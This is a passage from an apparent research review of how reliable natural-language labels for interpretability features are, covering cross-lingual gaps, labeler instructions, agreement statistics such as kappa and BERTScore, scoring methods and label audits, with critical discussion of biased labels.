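The miss rate for Serbian averages 30.1 percent, roughly four times the 7.3 percent (about 102 misses) for English paraphrases. In at least 125 pairs (482 − 357), the feature responded to the Latin version but not the Cyrillic one, although only the alphabet had changed.

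| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

The rates for the two alphabets are almost equal in the early layers and diverge in the deeper ones, while the rate for English falls. At layer 53, about two thirds of the features still responded to the Cyrillic version, whereas about 95 percent of them did not respond to unrelated sentences. So the labels are much less reliable in Serbian but still useful.

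Karne suggests that the order of the languages reflects the model's training data. English is the main language of about 40 to 45 percent of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian of 6 to 7 percent and Serbian of less than 0.3 percent. By one estimate, about 70 percent of Serbian text online is in Latin script. Gemma's training data may have different proportions, and the study did not vary them, so this is only a plausible explanation. The order could also arise because the model splits Cyrillic into more tokens, but differences in token count explained only about 3 percent of the variation in how many features the two Serbian versions shared.

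### Two explainers and the range of a label

Karne repeated the test with labels from two explainers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At layer 53, misses were 1.35 times as common in Cyrillic as in Latin script with Claude's labels and 1.36 times as common with Gemini's. This similarity suggests that the gap doesn't come from one explainer's wording, such as a tendency to use overly broad terms, since it would then probably change with the explainer.

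This agreement is not very surprising, because the labels only determine which features enter the count. Whether a pair counts as a miss depends on the network's activity, which the labels do not affect. Karne also ran the test without discarding any labels, and the ratios between the alphabets were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The gap is therefore a property of the features, and rewording the labels would not remove it.

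A label could still account for the gap by stating its range, meaning the languages, scripts and kinds of text in which the feature behaves as the label predicts. "Political leaders" mentions no language, so a reader will assume it applies to all of them. For the feature in the example, "political leaders, less reliably in Serbian Cyrillic" might be more accurate. Neither explainer had evidence for this qualification if its top examples were mostly in English. An explainer with examples from 15 languages, like the one in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), would at least have had a chance to detect the difference.

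Labelers leave out "English" much as caption writers leave out "white" when describing people. A feature that responded only to Serbian text would probably get a label that mentions Serbian, while a feature that works best in English gets a label that mentions no language. Caption writers can see the skin color they leave out, but an explainer shown only English examples has no evidence of whether the feature would respond to other languages.

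The omission matters most when someone uses a feature to detect problems. Karne gives the hypothetical case of an auditor who relies on a feature labeled "deception". If the feature responds mainly to English, deceptive text in Serbian Cyrillic could pass unnoticed, and the auditor would not know this from the label.

### How far the Serbian results reach

Some of the misses occur because the label was already incomplete in English, not because of anything specific to Serbian. Karne inspected 60 misses by hand and judged that 92 percent of the labels described their top-activating examples at least partly, but that the labeled concept was present, at least partly, in only 58 percent of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labeled "emergency preparedness" had been active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. The label never fit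 that sentence, so it gave no reason to expect the feature to be active on the Serbian version.

This check cannot correct the miss rates, because Karne inspected only misses. The label may fit the sentence just as rarely in the pairs where the feature did respond. Karne was also the only judge and could see which script each miss came from. Still, the result suggests that part of the problem is labels that describe the top examples well but other inputs poorly, whatever the language.

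The anchors also enlarge the gap between English and Serbian. Every feature tested had already responded to the English original, so it was likely to respond to an English paraphrase. Russian had the same advantage. If Karne had selected features using Serbian and Russian, English would probably have done worse. Karne therefore describes the differences between languages as upper bounds. Comparing the two alphabets avoids this problem, because neither Serbian version was an anchor and the anchors include one text in each alphabet.

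Three languages are too few to establish a general rule, especially since Serbian and Russian are closely related. All the labels came from one service, Neuronpedia, and Karne did not vary the number of examples the explainers received. The label test covered only Gemma 3 models. The pattern also appeared in two smaller models from that family and was more severe in the smallest, where the miss rates near the last layer were 49.4 percent for Latin script and 58.2 percent for Cyrillic.

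Karne recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that activated on a leader's name in the middle of a Serbian sentence and was inactive by the end would count as a miss. This could affect the comparison of English with Serbian, which has a different word order, but it is less likely to explain a difference between two spellings of the same words. A related feature might also activate in place of the inactive one, in which case the model has not lost the content.

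### What the instructions ask for

Two labelers with the same excerpts may still write different labels because they received different instructions. Instructions may be one reason why the annotators in the study by Marks and colleagues named topics and overlooked plural nouns. Each annotator saw the tokens that activated the feature most, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched the feature off, and a series of excerpts with the active tokens shaded. They might have needed only a glance at the shaded tokens to notice that all of them were plural.

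After writing a description, the annotators rated the feature's "semantic complexity" from 0 to 100. Since "semantic" refers to meaning, this wording may have led them to think that a good description should be about meaning too. Marks and colleagues recommend trying other instructions but did not try any.

Explainers sometimes make the same mistake. Meng and colleagues found a feature that Neuronpedia labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", although the token that activated it most was consistently "forever". The label wrongly suggests that the feature also responds to "permanent" and "eternal". Explainers also make the opposite mistake. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labeled "third-person singular verbs" but that responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts written to fit the published label did not activate the feature. Each example was chosen to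 show the advantages of the paper's own method, so the two do not show which mistake is more common.

Instructions can make it easier for a labeler to name a grammatical pattern. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), graduate students described what groups of examples had in common. Under the instructions, they had to say whether the pattern lay mainly in the token itself, in the context, style or structure, or in the topic, and then mark it as semantic, syntactic or neither. A student who had thought only of topics would have had to consider the alternatives. The students could also look up unfamiliar words and names on the web, which would help with slang or a foreign television series.

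The prompt in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) allows GPT-4o mini to answer "Unlabelable" when the sentences have nothing in common, so it does not have to invent a pattern. Otherwise it must find the most specific thread that connects them. If the top examples of a wedding feature all happen to mention churches, this instruction favors the label "church weddings" over "weddings", and an accident of the sample becomes part of the label. The prompt also requires every answer to be in English, so a feature for a custom with no English name would get a paraphrase or the name of the nearest English equivalent.

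*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives its explainer a list of feature types, such as features that respond to particular tokens and features that promote particular words in the output. The explainer must treat the excerpts as its main evidence and consider the promoted words only when they form a clear pattern. These rules could prevent some mistakes, but the prompt also forbids hedging and filler, so the explainer may leave out words such as "mainly" and "usually". Without such words, it is hard to describe a feature that responds to political leaders mainly in English, even if the excerpts show that pattern.

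## What agreement between labelers does and does not show

A researcher who doubts a label can ask a second person to describe the same examples. If the two descriptions match, the label seems to depend less on one person's habits. Many studies of feature labels report a measure of agreement for this reason. The measures differ in what they count as agreement and in how they allow for chance, so high figures in two studies may mean quite different things.

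### Agreement on yes-or-no questions

Raw agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. Suppose Ana and Ben each judge whether 100 feature labels fit the features' examples. Both accept 40 labels and both reject 40. Of the other 20, each accepts ten that the other rejects, so their raw agreement is 80 percent.

Some of this agreement could be luck. Ana and Ben each accept half of the labels, so they would agree on about half of them even if they were tossing coins. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this:

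kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

In a second set of 100 features, Ana and Ben both accept 90 labels, and each accepts five of the other ten that the other rejects. Their raw agreement rises to 90 percent. But each now accepts 95 percent of the labels, and two people who did so at random would agree 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

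Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1 are also common. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of raters and with missing answers, and it can count a small difference on a rating scale as less serious than a large one. AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For yes-or-no questions, its expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of "yes" answers. This gives 0.50 for the first set of features and 0.095 for the second.

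| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the label | 40 | 90 |
| Both reject it | 40 | 0 |
| Only Ana accepts it | 10 | 5 |
| Only Ben accepts it | 10 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.60 | 0.89 |

For the second set, AC1 is high because Ana and Ben nearly always gave the same answer. Kappa is close to zero because they never rejected the same label, so their answers give no evidence that they can tell a bad label from a good one. Two raters who accepted every label without reading it would have an AC1 of 1 and an undefined kappa, because kappa's formula would divide zero by zero. When raters accept almost every label, researchers should publish the counts as well as the statistic. They could also mix in labels taken from other features and see whether the raters reject them.

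### Agreement when people write their own labels

These statistics require a fixed set of answers, but freely written labels seldom match word for word, so researchers compare them with measures of text similarity. BLEU counts the words and short sequences of words that two texts share. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word's meaning in context, pairs each word with the most similar one in the other text, and averages the similarities. "Antique cars" and "old automobiles" have similar meanings but share no words, so they would have a low BLEU score but a higher BERTScore.

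*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that the labels used to train MILAN had an average BERTScore between annotators of 0.17 to 0.27, depending on the network. Researchers often rescale BERTScore so that unrelated sentences score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Unscaled scores are rarely this low, so Hernandez and colleagues probably rescaled theirs. If so, the annotators' labels were more alike than unrelated sentences but far from identical.

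The descriptions behind this average match more closely for some neurons than for others. For one neuron, the three annotators wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other", which mean nearly the same thing. For another, they wrote "chains, poles and animals", "long, thin objects" and "brown snakes". One annotator listed what was in the images, another described a shape, and the third named an animal that has that shape.

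MILAN's own labels scored higher against the human labels than the human labels did against each other.

| Network and training images | Between annotators | MILAN and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

The table does not show that MILAN describes neurons better than a typical person, because its two columns may not be comparable. Hernandez and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three human labels when they scored MILAN. The standard BERTScore software compares a text with each of several references and keeps the highest score. Suppose a new label has similarities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 to the three human labels. Its score is 0.23 if the researchers average them and 0.40 if they keep the highest. That difference is larger than any gap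 in the table.

Even a fair comparison would not show that MILAN was more accurate, because a model that learns to predict typical descriptions will tend to write one that is close to all the annotators' descriptions. Three annotators described one neuron as "the legs of animals", "legs of birds and animals" and "upper portion of animal legs". The label "animal legs" would match all three well, even if the neuron responded only to the upper portion of the legs.

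Comparing labelers' words can also lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing their meanings. *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space* (Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) studied a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of numbers into an image. Changing the numbers in a particular direction changes the image, for example by adding snow. Online workers saw an image before and after such a change and described the main differences. These directions produce changes in a picture instead of responding to inputs, so they are not features in the usual sense, but the workers' task was similar to that of feature labelers.

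The researchers compared their way of choosing directions with an existing method, GANSpace, and with random directions. For each method, they collected ten descriptions of each of 600 directions.

| How the directions were chosen | Distinct words | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| The researchers' method | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

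Workers' descriptions of the directions chosen by the new method had the lowest agreement in wording (BLEU) but the highest in meaning (BERTScore). The BERTScore lead over random directions is only 0.018, which is weak evidence that the new directions are clearer. The BLEU scores are more instructive because agreement on words falls as the vocabulary grows, since people who draw on fewer words will choose the same ones more often. The experts who wrote "plural nouns" for 101 features would probably have high BLEU agreement, even though that label does not distinguish those features from one another.

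An overall similarity score such as BERTScore can be high even when labelers disagree about the one word that carries a judgment. For example, one worker wrote that snow had appeared and that the sky had "eerie dark clouds". Another description that mentioned snow and dark clouds would match this one closely whether or not it called the clouds eerie.

### Agreement on judging labels and predicting activity

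Studies of SAE features often ask people to judge an existing label or to predict a feature's activity. Agreement tends to be higher on these tasks, partly because raters choose from only a few answers and partly because those who judge an existing label all start from the same words.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built a system that explains what activates an SAE feature, which words the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated how plausible the connection was for 40 features, without seeing each other's answers or the system's scores. A rating of at least 4 out of 5 counted as a pass. The researchers agreed on whether 37 of the features passed (92.5 percent raw agreement, kappa 0.826). With only 40 features, one more disagreement would have lowered kappa to about 0.77.

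The same researchers also judged whether the inputs and the promoted words had the same meaning, different but related meanings, or no supported connection. They agreed on only 28 of the 40 features, with a kappa of 0.576, which implies that the agreement expected by chance was about 29 percent. When two people use three categories at the same rates, chance agreement is at least a third, so these two must have used the categories at different rates. Some of their disagreement therefore probably came from consistently drawing the lines between categories in different places.

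In one example from the study, a feature active on the word "alone" promotes words such as "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel", and Liu and colleagues' system generated the explanation that cues of isolation evoke strongly negative feelings. The promoted words are a measured effect, but "alone" also occurs in phrases such as "let alone" and "this fact alone", which have nothing to do with isolation. Two raters who both think of solitude as unpleasant might judge the explanation plausible without considering those uses. Neuronpedia's label for the feature, "Isolation and individualism", also adds a social value.

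*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked GPT-5-mini as a scorer by comparing its predictions with those of three people. The people wrote their own labels for 30 features and used them to predict which of 15 new texts would activate each feature. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using labels written by a language model. On average, the people's predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3 percent of the time.

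The 97.3 percent figure is raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. If one text in 15 activated a typical feature, raters who accepted texts at that rate would agree by chance about 88 percent of the time, and kappa, which corrects for chance, would be about 0.78. If four in 15 did, kappa would be about 0.93. The agreement is strong in both cases, but it concerns which texts activate a feature, not how the feature is worded. Someone who wrote "youths in a street" and someone who wrote "lads in a street" could make identical predictions.

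The reverse can also happen. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe two features of an image model. Most described one as "branches" and the other as "water", and Gemma, the language model in the study, gave similar descriptions. The participants then predicted how strongly each feature would respond to different parts of new images, and the researchers measured how well these predictions correlated with the feature's activity.

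| Feature | Gemma | Average for participants | Standard deviation between participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| "Water" | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The spread for "water" is wide, although most people had named the same thing. They may have disagreed about whether wet sand or a reflection counts as water, or some may have found the rating task harder. Seven of the 16 participants recognized all or almost all of the images that did not activate the feature at all. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, those seven had also written more detailed descriptions. Two features are too few for a general conclusion, but the result suggests that labelers who choose the same word may still understand the feature differently.

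Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, compared people's predictions with recorded activity. Five clinicians read the labels of 30 features from a medical search system and predicted whether each feature would activate on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages, with three misses and no false alarms. This comparison gives evidence of accuracy, which agreement alone cannot. But the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automatic scores, so typical labels may be less accurate, and an average can be right even when two of the five clinicians are wrong.

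### From "they agree" to "they are right"

The argument that a label is right because labelers agree on it depends on several premises:

1. The labelers agree about the aspect of the label that is in doubt, such as its wording.
2. They agree more often than chance or a small vocabulary would explain.
3. They reached their answers separately and do not share a source of error.
4. The evidence they saw can settle whether the label is right.

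Kappa and similar statistics help with chance agreement but cannot reveal an error that all the labelers share.

How much agreement between labelers shows about accuracy depends on whether they share their errors. Suppose each labeler has an 80 percent chance of giving a set of photographs the accurate label "young men in a street" and a 20 percent chance of giving it the inaccurate label "gang members". If three labelers err independently, the chance that all three choose the accurate label is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the chance that all three choose the inaccurate one is 0.2³ = 0.008. When all three agree, they are therefore right in 0.512 / 0.520 = 98.5 percent of cases.

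If the mistake instead comes from a stereotype that all three labelers hold, and the same photographs bring it out in all of them, they will always agree but be right only 80 percent of the time, no better than one labeler working alone. Their perfect agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than partial agreement between independent labelers. Real labelers will fall somewhere between full independence and fully shared mistakes, as the Flickr30K workers did when three out of five separately wrote about a manager and an employee.

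Labelers who have learned the same things are not independent, even if they work separately. The two raters in Liu and colleagues' study were both SAE researchers, who may be used to labels that would puzzle other readers. Jin and colleagues, who work at universities in China, recruited their annotators on campus and describe them as having high-school-level English. These annotators could evidently recognize which texts fit a label, but they might not notice that an English word sounds disparaging.

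Expertise can also prevent a shared mistake. Five people without medical training might all wrongly predict that a feature labeled "kidney stones" would not activate on a passage that used only the technical term "urolithiasis", which a clinician would recognize. Since age, gender, race and education predict individual ratings only weakly, recruiting a demographically varied group may not be enough. Raters also need to differ in knowledge relevant to the label, such as whether they speak the dialect or know the custom it describes.

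Even fully independent labelers will make the same mistake if their excerpts happen to share an irrelevant detail, such as a mention of a church. Labelers also cannot learn from the excerpts whether the word "youths" sounds hostile, no matter how many people read them.

### When labelers see a suggestion first

Researchers increasingly label features with several language models and check whether the labels agree. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that helps experts find faulty labels among 16,384 SAE features of Gemma 2 9B. The program uses labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and treats agreement between them as a sign of reliability, much as social scientists do when several people code the same interview.

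The program splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. The weights of each label's phrases add up to 1. The program multiplies each group's total weight by 0 if all its phrases come from one explainer, by 0.5 if they come from two and by 1 if they come from all three. The consensus score is the sum of these products divided by 3.

Suppose the excerpts are about young men in a street. One explainer writes "gang members", another writes "young men", and the third writes "young men" and "city streets". The group "young men" has a weight of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 and comes from two explainers, so it contributes 0.75. The other phrases contribute nothing, and the consensus score is 0.75 / 3 = 0.25. If all three explainers had written "gang members", the score would have been the maximum of 1.

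Kim and colleagues concede that agreement between explainers may reflect shared biases, and they add automatic scores as a second check. The three models probably learned from overlapping web text, so all three could have learned a stereotype that is common on the web.

Three interpretability researchers tried the program. For each feature, they could see its activating examples and the phrases the explainers agreed on. Two of them studied the examples first and formed their own idea of the feature. The third read the suggested phrases first. For one feature, the suggestion was the word "missing". This researcher looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and marked the label as inadequate. The researcher then noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label. The same researcher reversed two other judgments in a similar way.

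Kim and colleagues attribute the three reversals to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. They recommend looking at the examples before seeing any suggestion. The advice is sensible, but the evidence is thin. "Citation omitted" does describe something missing, so the final judgment may well have been correct. The suggestion may have led the researcher to look too literally for the word "missing" at first, or to accept loose matches later. We can't tell which from one person's behavior. A better test would randomly assign people to see the suggestion before or after the examples, and would include some wrong suggestions. If people accepted wrong suggestions more often when they saw them before the examples, that would be clear evidence of anchoring.

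Bouchacourt and Brison's result suggests that labels also make language models agree with one another. Three models read the same texts and predicted whether features would activate on them. Their predictions correlated at 0.49 to 0.83 when they worked from written descriptions and at 0.17 to 0.56 when they worked from example passages, depending on the dataset and the pair of models. The descriptions also made the predictions more accurate, so some of the extra agreement came from better information. But a wrong description could also make all three models agree on the wrong answer, because they would all be working from the same words.

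Raters have to read a label to judge it, so there is always a risk that the label will anchor their judgment. Liu and colleagues hid other raters' answers, which removed only one possible anchor. Jin and colleagues avoided more of the problem by having annotators write their own labels before predicting anything.

### What disagreement can reveal

Kim and colleagues also tested whether combining the three researchers' judgments made them more accurate. The researchers had sorted some features by hand into five categories, such as well explained, missing a pattern in spelling or grammar, or active on unrelated texts, and a classifier trained on those features sorted the rest. On F1 averaged over the categories, where 1 is perfect, the researchers scored 0.37 to 0.41 individually and 0.62 together.

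Most of the improvement came from sorting more features by hand. Replacing the classifier's guesses with another researcher's judgment changed 259 answers, for a net gain of 158 correct ones. Majority voting changed only 21 answers, for a net gain of nine. One of the paper's authors decided which answers were correct after consulting a language model's reasoning, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this standard reflects the author's interpretation and is not independent ground truth.

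Kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The researchers differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a feature well explained rather than active on unrelated texts, which suggests that the boundary between the two categories was unclear. A majority vote would settle each case without clarifying that boundary, but clearer instructions could fix it.

Disagreement about free labels can be just as useful, because different kinds of disagreement call for different checks.

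| Two labels for one feature | What may explain the difference | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| "Brown snakes" and "long, thin objects" | How general the description is | Whether ropes and pipes activate the feature |
| "Unusual vehicles" and "street organs" | What the labelers recognize | Whether other unusual vehicles activate it |
| "Gang members" and "young men in a street" | An assumption about the people | Whether anything in the photographs shows a gang |
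| "Youths" and "lads" | The attitude a word conveys | How different readers understand each word |

A single similarity score would reduce all four rows to one number. Majority voting could also choose the worse label. If one labeler in five recognizes a street organ, "unusual vehicles" will win the vote. Schwettmann and colleagues similarly concentrated on terms that appeared more than once when they built their vocabulary. About half of their 2,800 distinct terms appeared only once. Dropping such terms removes mistakes and odd phrasing, but it may also remove the description from the most knowledgeable labeler.

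MILAN's annotators worked quickly, so some of their disagreements are probably due to haste. Researchers can estimate how many by asking the same people to label some features again after a few weeks. If people differ from their own earlier labels as much as they differ from other people's, most of the disagreement is noise. If they repeat their own choices but differ from others, the difference between labelers is real, and researchers should keep the labels separate and record who wrote each one.

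## What scoring tests can catch in a label's wording

Scoring compares a label with the network's recorded activity, so it can expose a mistake even if every labeler makes it. Many researchers therefore treat a high score as a sign that the label is right. A label that scores well can still be an unfair description in several ways, some of which better tests can fix.

### Four scoring methods

The four main methods all start from a finished label. Suppose the label is "African American English" and one test passage is "He be working Tuesdays."

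In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads the label and the passage and predicts how strongly the feature is active on each token. It might give "be" a 9 out of 10 and "Tuesdays" a 2. Researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and recorded values across all tokens, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. Usually, half the passages come from the feature's top examples and half are random, because a purely random sample would hardly ever contain an active token.

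In detection, the scorer reads a mixture of active and silent passages and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active anywhere in each one, without having to find the word responsible. The score reflects how often the scorer is right.

In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. The marks are on the tokens where the feature was active in the correct examples, and in the wrong place in the others. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced detection and fuzzing, note that a label that names the right tokens but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

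Intervention scoring changes the network instead of only observing it. Researchers raise the feature's activity while the model continues a prompt, and also let the model continue the same prompt normally. A scorer then estimates how probable the label is as a description of each text:

score = average of [log p(label | altered text) − log p(label | normal text)]

If the label has a probability of 0.02 given the altered text and 0.005 given the normal text, that pair contributes ln 4, or about 1.39. A very strong intervention could make the model repeat a single word, which would be easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare interventions only when they shift the model's predictions by the same amount. This method suits features such as the one that makes a model write about reputation. That feature's detection score was only 0.6, when guessing would give about 0.5.

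Paulo and colleagues also compared their scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing had the highest rank correlation (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). The raters chose among four answers, ranging from a label unrelated to the text to one that describes the tokens' activation. None of the answers concerned wording, so a rater who found a label accurate but insulting would still have given it the top rating.

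### A dialect label and two sets of passages

Detection can give the same score to a label that disparages a dialect and one that names it neutrally. Suppose a feature is active on ten passages of African American English (AAE) and silent on ten passages from news reports. Given the label "ungrammatical slang", a scorer that judges AAE by the rules of standard English predicts activity on the ten AAE passages and none on the news passages, so all 20 predictions are correct. The label "African American English" also scores 20 out of 20.

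If we replace the news with ten posts from Leeds and Sydney that are full of local slang and typing errors, the feature does not activate on any of them.

| Label | AAE and news reports | AAE and other slang with errors |
|---|---|---|
| "Ungrammatical slang" | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| "African American English" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| "Ungrammatical African American English" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
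| "Sloppy Black English" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With the new passages, predictions based on the label "ungrammatical slang" are no better than guessing. The test has shown that the feature doesn't respond to ungrammatical slang in general.

But the label in the third row also falsely claims that AAE is ungrammatical, and it still gets a perfect score. The scorer only has to recognize the dialect, and the word "ungrammatical" does not change which passages it picks. Showing that the claim is false requires knowledge of AAE grammar, which no record of activity contains. The last label adds contemptuous wording and passes for the same reason.

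The drop to 10 also depends on the scorer applying "ungrammatical slang" to all writers alike. A scorer that associates the phrase with Black speakers might attribute the typing errors to haste and treat the Leeds slang as regional usage. It would then predict that the feature stays inactive on all ten posts, and the label would again score 20 out of 20. If the explainer had the same association, both models would interpret the label the same way, but a person reading it in a directory would expect the feature to respond to slang from Leeds. Hofmann and colleagues found associations of this kind in older language models, so the possibility is worth testing.

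One precaution is to use different models as explainer and scorer. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 24B each write descriptions and test the other's. This helps only if the two models do not share a prejudice. Having AAE speakers score the same labels would be a stronger check, especially if researchers looked at the individual passages where people and models disagreed.

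### Why broad labels score well

The passages from Leeds and Sydney were chosen to be difficult. Most pipelines draw silent passages at random, which seldom yields such cases. Suppose a collection of 100,000 passages contains 100 in AAE and 900 in other kinds of slang with errors. Van der Ben and colleagues use ten random silent passages per feature for detection, which would have about a 9 percent chance of including any of the 900. Paulo and colleagues use 100 silent passages with 100 active ones, so about one of the 900 would appear on average, and the score for "ungrammatical slang" would fall by half a percentage point. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the selection of silent examples needs more work.

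Testing the label on the whole collection would not necessarily help, because some formulas hardly register the error. "Ungrammatical slang" covers all 100 passages on which the feature is active and 900 of the 99,900 on which it is silent. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on active and silent passages, is

(100/100 + 99,000/99,900) / 2 = 0.995

Intersection over union, the measure used in *Network Dissection*, divides the passages that are both active and covered by those that are either:

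100 / 1,000 = 0.10

The same predictions therefore score 99.5 percent on one measure and 10 percent on the other. The feature is inactive on nine out of ten passages the label covers, but 99,000 easy cases keep the first score high despite those mistakes.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) checked 18 measures for this weakness. They made two worse versions of a neuron's correct label. One version imitated a label that is too narrow by randomly removing half of the inputs the correct label covered. The other imitated a label that is too broad by adding random inputs until it covered twice as many. A sound measure should score both versions lower than the correct label, but only five of the 18 did so reliably, including ordinary correlation and intersection over union.

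The table shows how often some of the measures gave the broader label a lower score.

| Measure | Share of neurons for which the score fell |
|---|---|
| Share of the top examples that fit the label | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 54% |
| Correlation, half top examples and half random | 60% |
| Correlation, ordinary sample | 99.9% |

The first row describes a common procedure, in which people look at a feature's top examples and say whether the label fits. For a neuron that responds to pets, "animal" fits every example as well as "pet" does. The third row corresponds to the usual form of simulation. Its problem comes from the sample, since the same formula works well on an ordinary sample.

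Scoring tests can catch an overly broad label if they include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds up to 50 passages on which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active, and McCann's discrimination score relies on the same idea. Neither approach guarantees the right passages for a dialect. If no similar feature responds to slang from Leeds, the test may contain none unless someone thinks to add it.

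### Known answers and one-word differences

Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier. They scored many correct and incorrect labels for each neuron and checked whether the correct ones scored highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, and correlation on an even mix of top and random examples averaged 0.66.

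This is good evidence about which measures find the right concept, but weak evidence about wording, because the answer key uses ready-made class names, which, like "bridegroom", may not describe their neurons well.

Another kind of benchmark controls the inputs. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) matches SAE features with human-annotated concepts, then checks the matches on pairs of synthetic pictures that differ in exactly one attribute. If a feature matched to an attribute does not react when only that attribute changes, the match was probably a coincidence. With pictures of young men in a street, a pair that differed only in a hooded top could show whether "hooded" belongs in the label. No pair could do the same for "gang members", because gang membership is not itself visible. An image editor would have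 to add tattoos, clothing or a pose, and the pair would then test the feature's response to those details.

### The first large audit

Researchers discovered early on that labels with high scores could still contain many errors. In 2023, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* examined 300 of OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each one in a sentence. They checked these sentences by hand and found over 95 percent valid. They also searched a large corpus for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the label covered them.

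On average, the neurons were active on 64 percent of the phrases that their labels covered, and the labels covered 50 percent of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another. The labels were still far better than chance. Their F1 score, which combines the two percentages, averaged 0.56, compared with zero for labels assigned to random neurons. F1 had a correlation of only 0.1 with the original simulation scores, but this probably understates the relationship because all the labels came from the narrow range of simulation scores above 0.8.

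Huang and colleagues explain how a poor label can get a perfect simulation score. A neuron might respond only to "2000" while its label covers both "2000" and "2001". OpenAI's test used five top-activating passages and five random ones. If one passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about one in 2,000, so the test would almost never catch the error.

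Their second experiment tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. Given "The year after 2000 is", the model answers 2001. The researchers can run the model on "The year after 2023 is" while setting a neuron to the value it had for the year 2000. If that neuron represents the year and the model uses it, the answer should change to 2001. They ran such tests on groups of neurons with labels about numbers, verbs, times and places. On most tasks, changing the labeled neurons had about as much effect as changing randomly chosen ones. Labels about numbers did better, but choosing neurons directly by their activity worked better still.

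These results show that a label can be roughly right about when a neuron is active and still not help anyone change the model's behavior. We can't tell from them how today's labels for SAE features would perform, because they concern neurons in a model from 2019, and the effect of a concept may be spread over hundreds of neurons.

The wording of the labels made the audit harder. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". With a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items", the scorer has to decide whether to include only pizza toppings or all Italian food. When labels describe people, this vagueness gives the scorer's stereotypes more influence. A scorer can test "the word 'prison'" without relying on assumptions about prisoners, but to test "words related to criminals" it has to decide which people, neighborhoods and clothes are related to crime.

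### Tests that write their own examples

Some newer evaluations generate inputs from the label and check whether the feature responds. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) combines this test with three other measures.

| Measure | What it checks | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Whether texts written from the label activate the feature more than random texts do | The label is too imprecise to reproduce the pattern |
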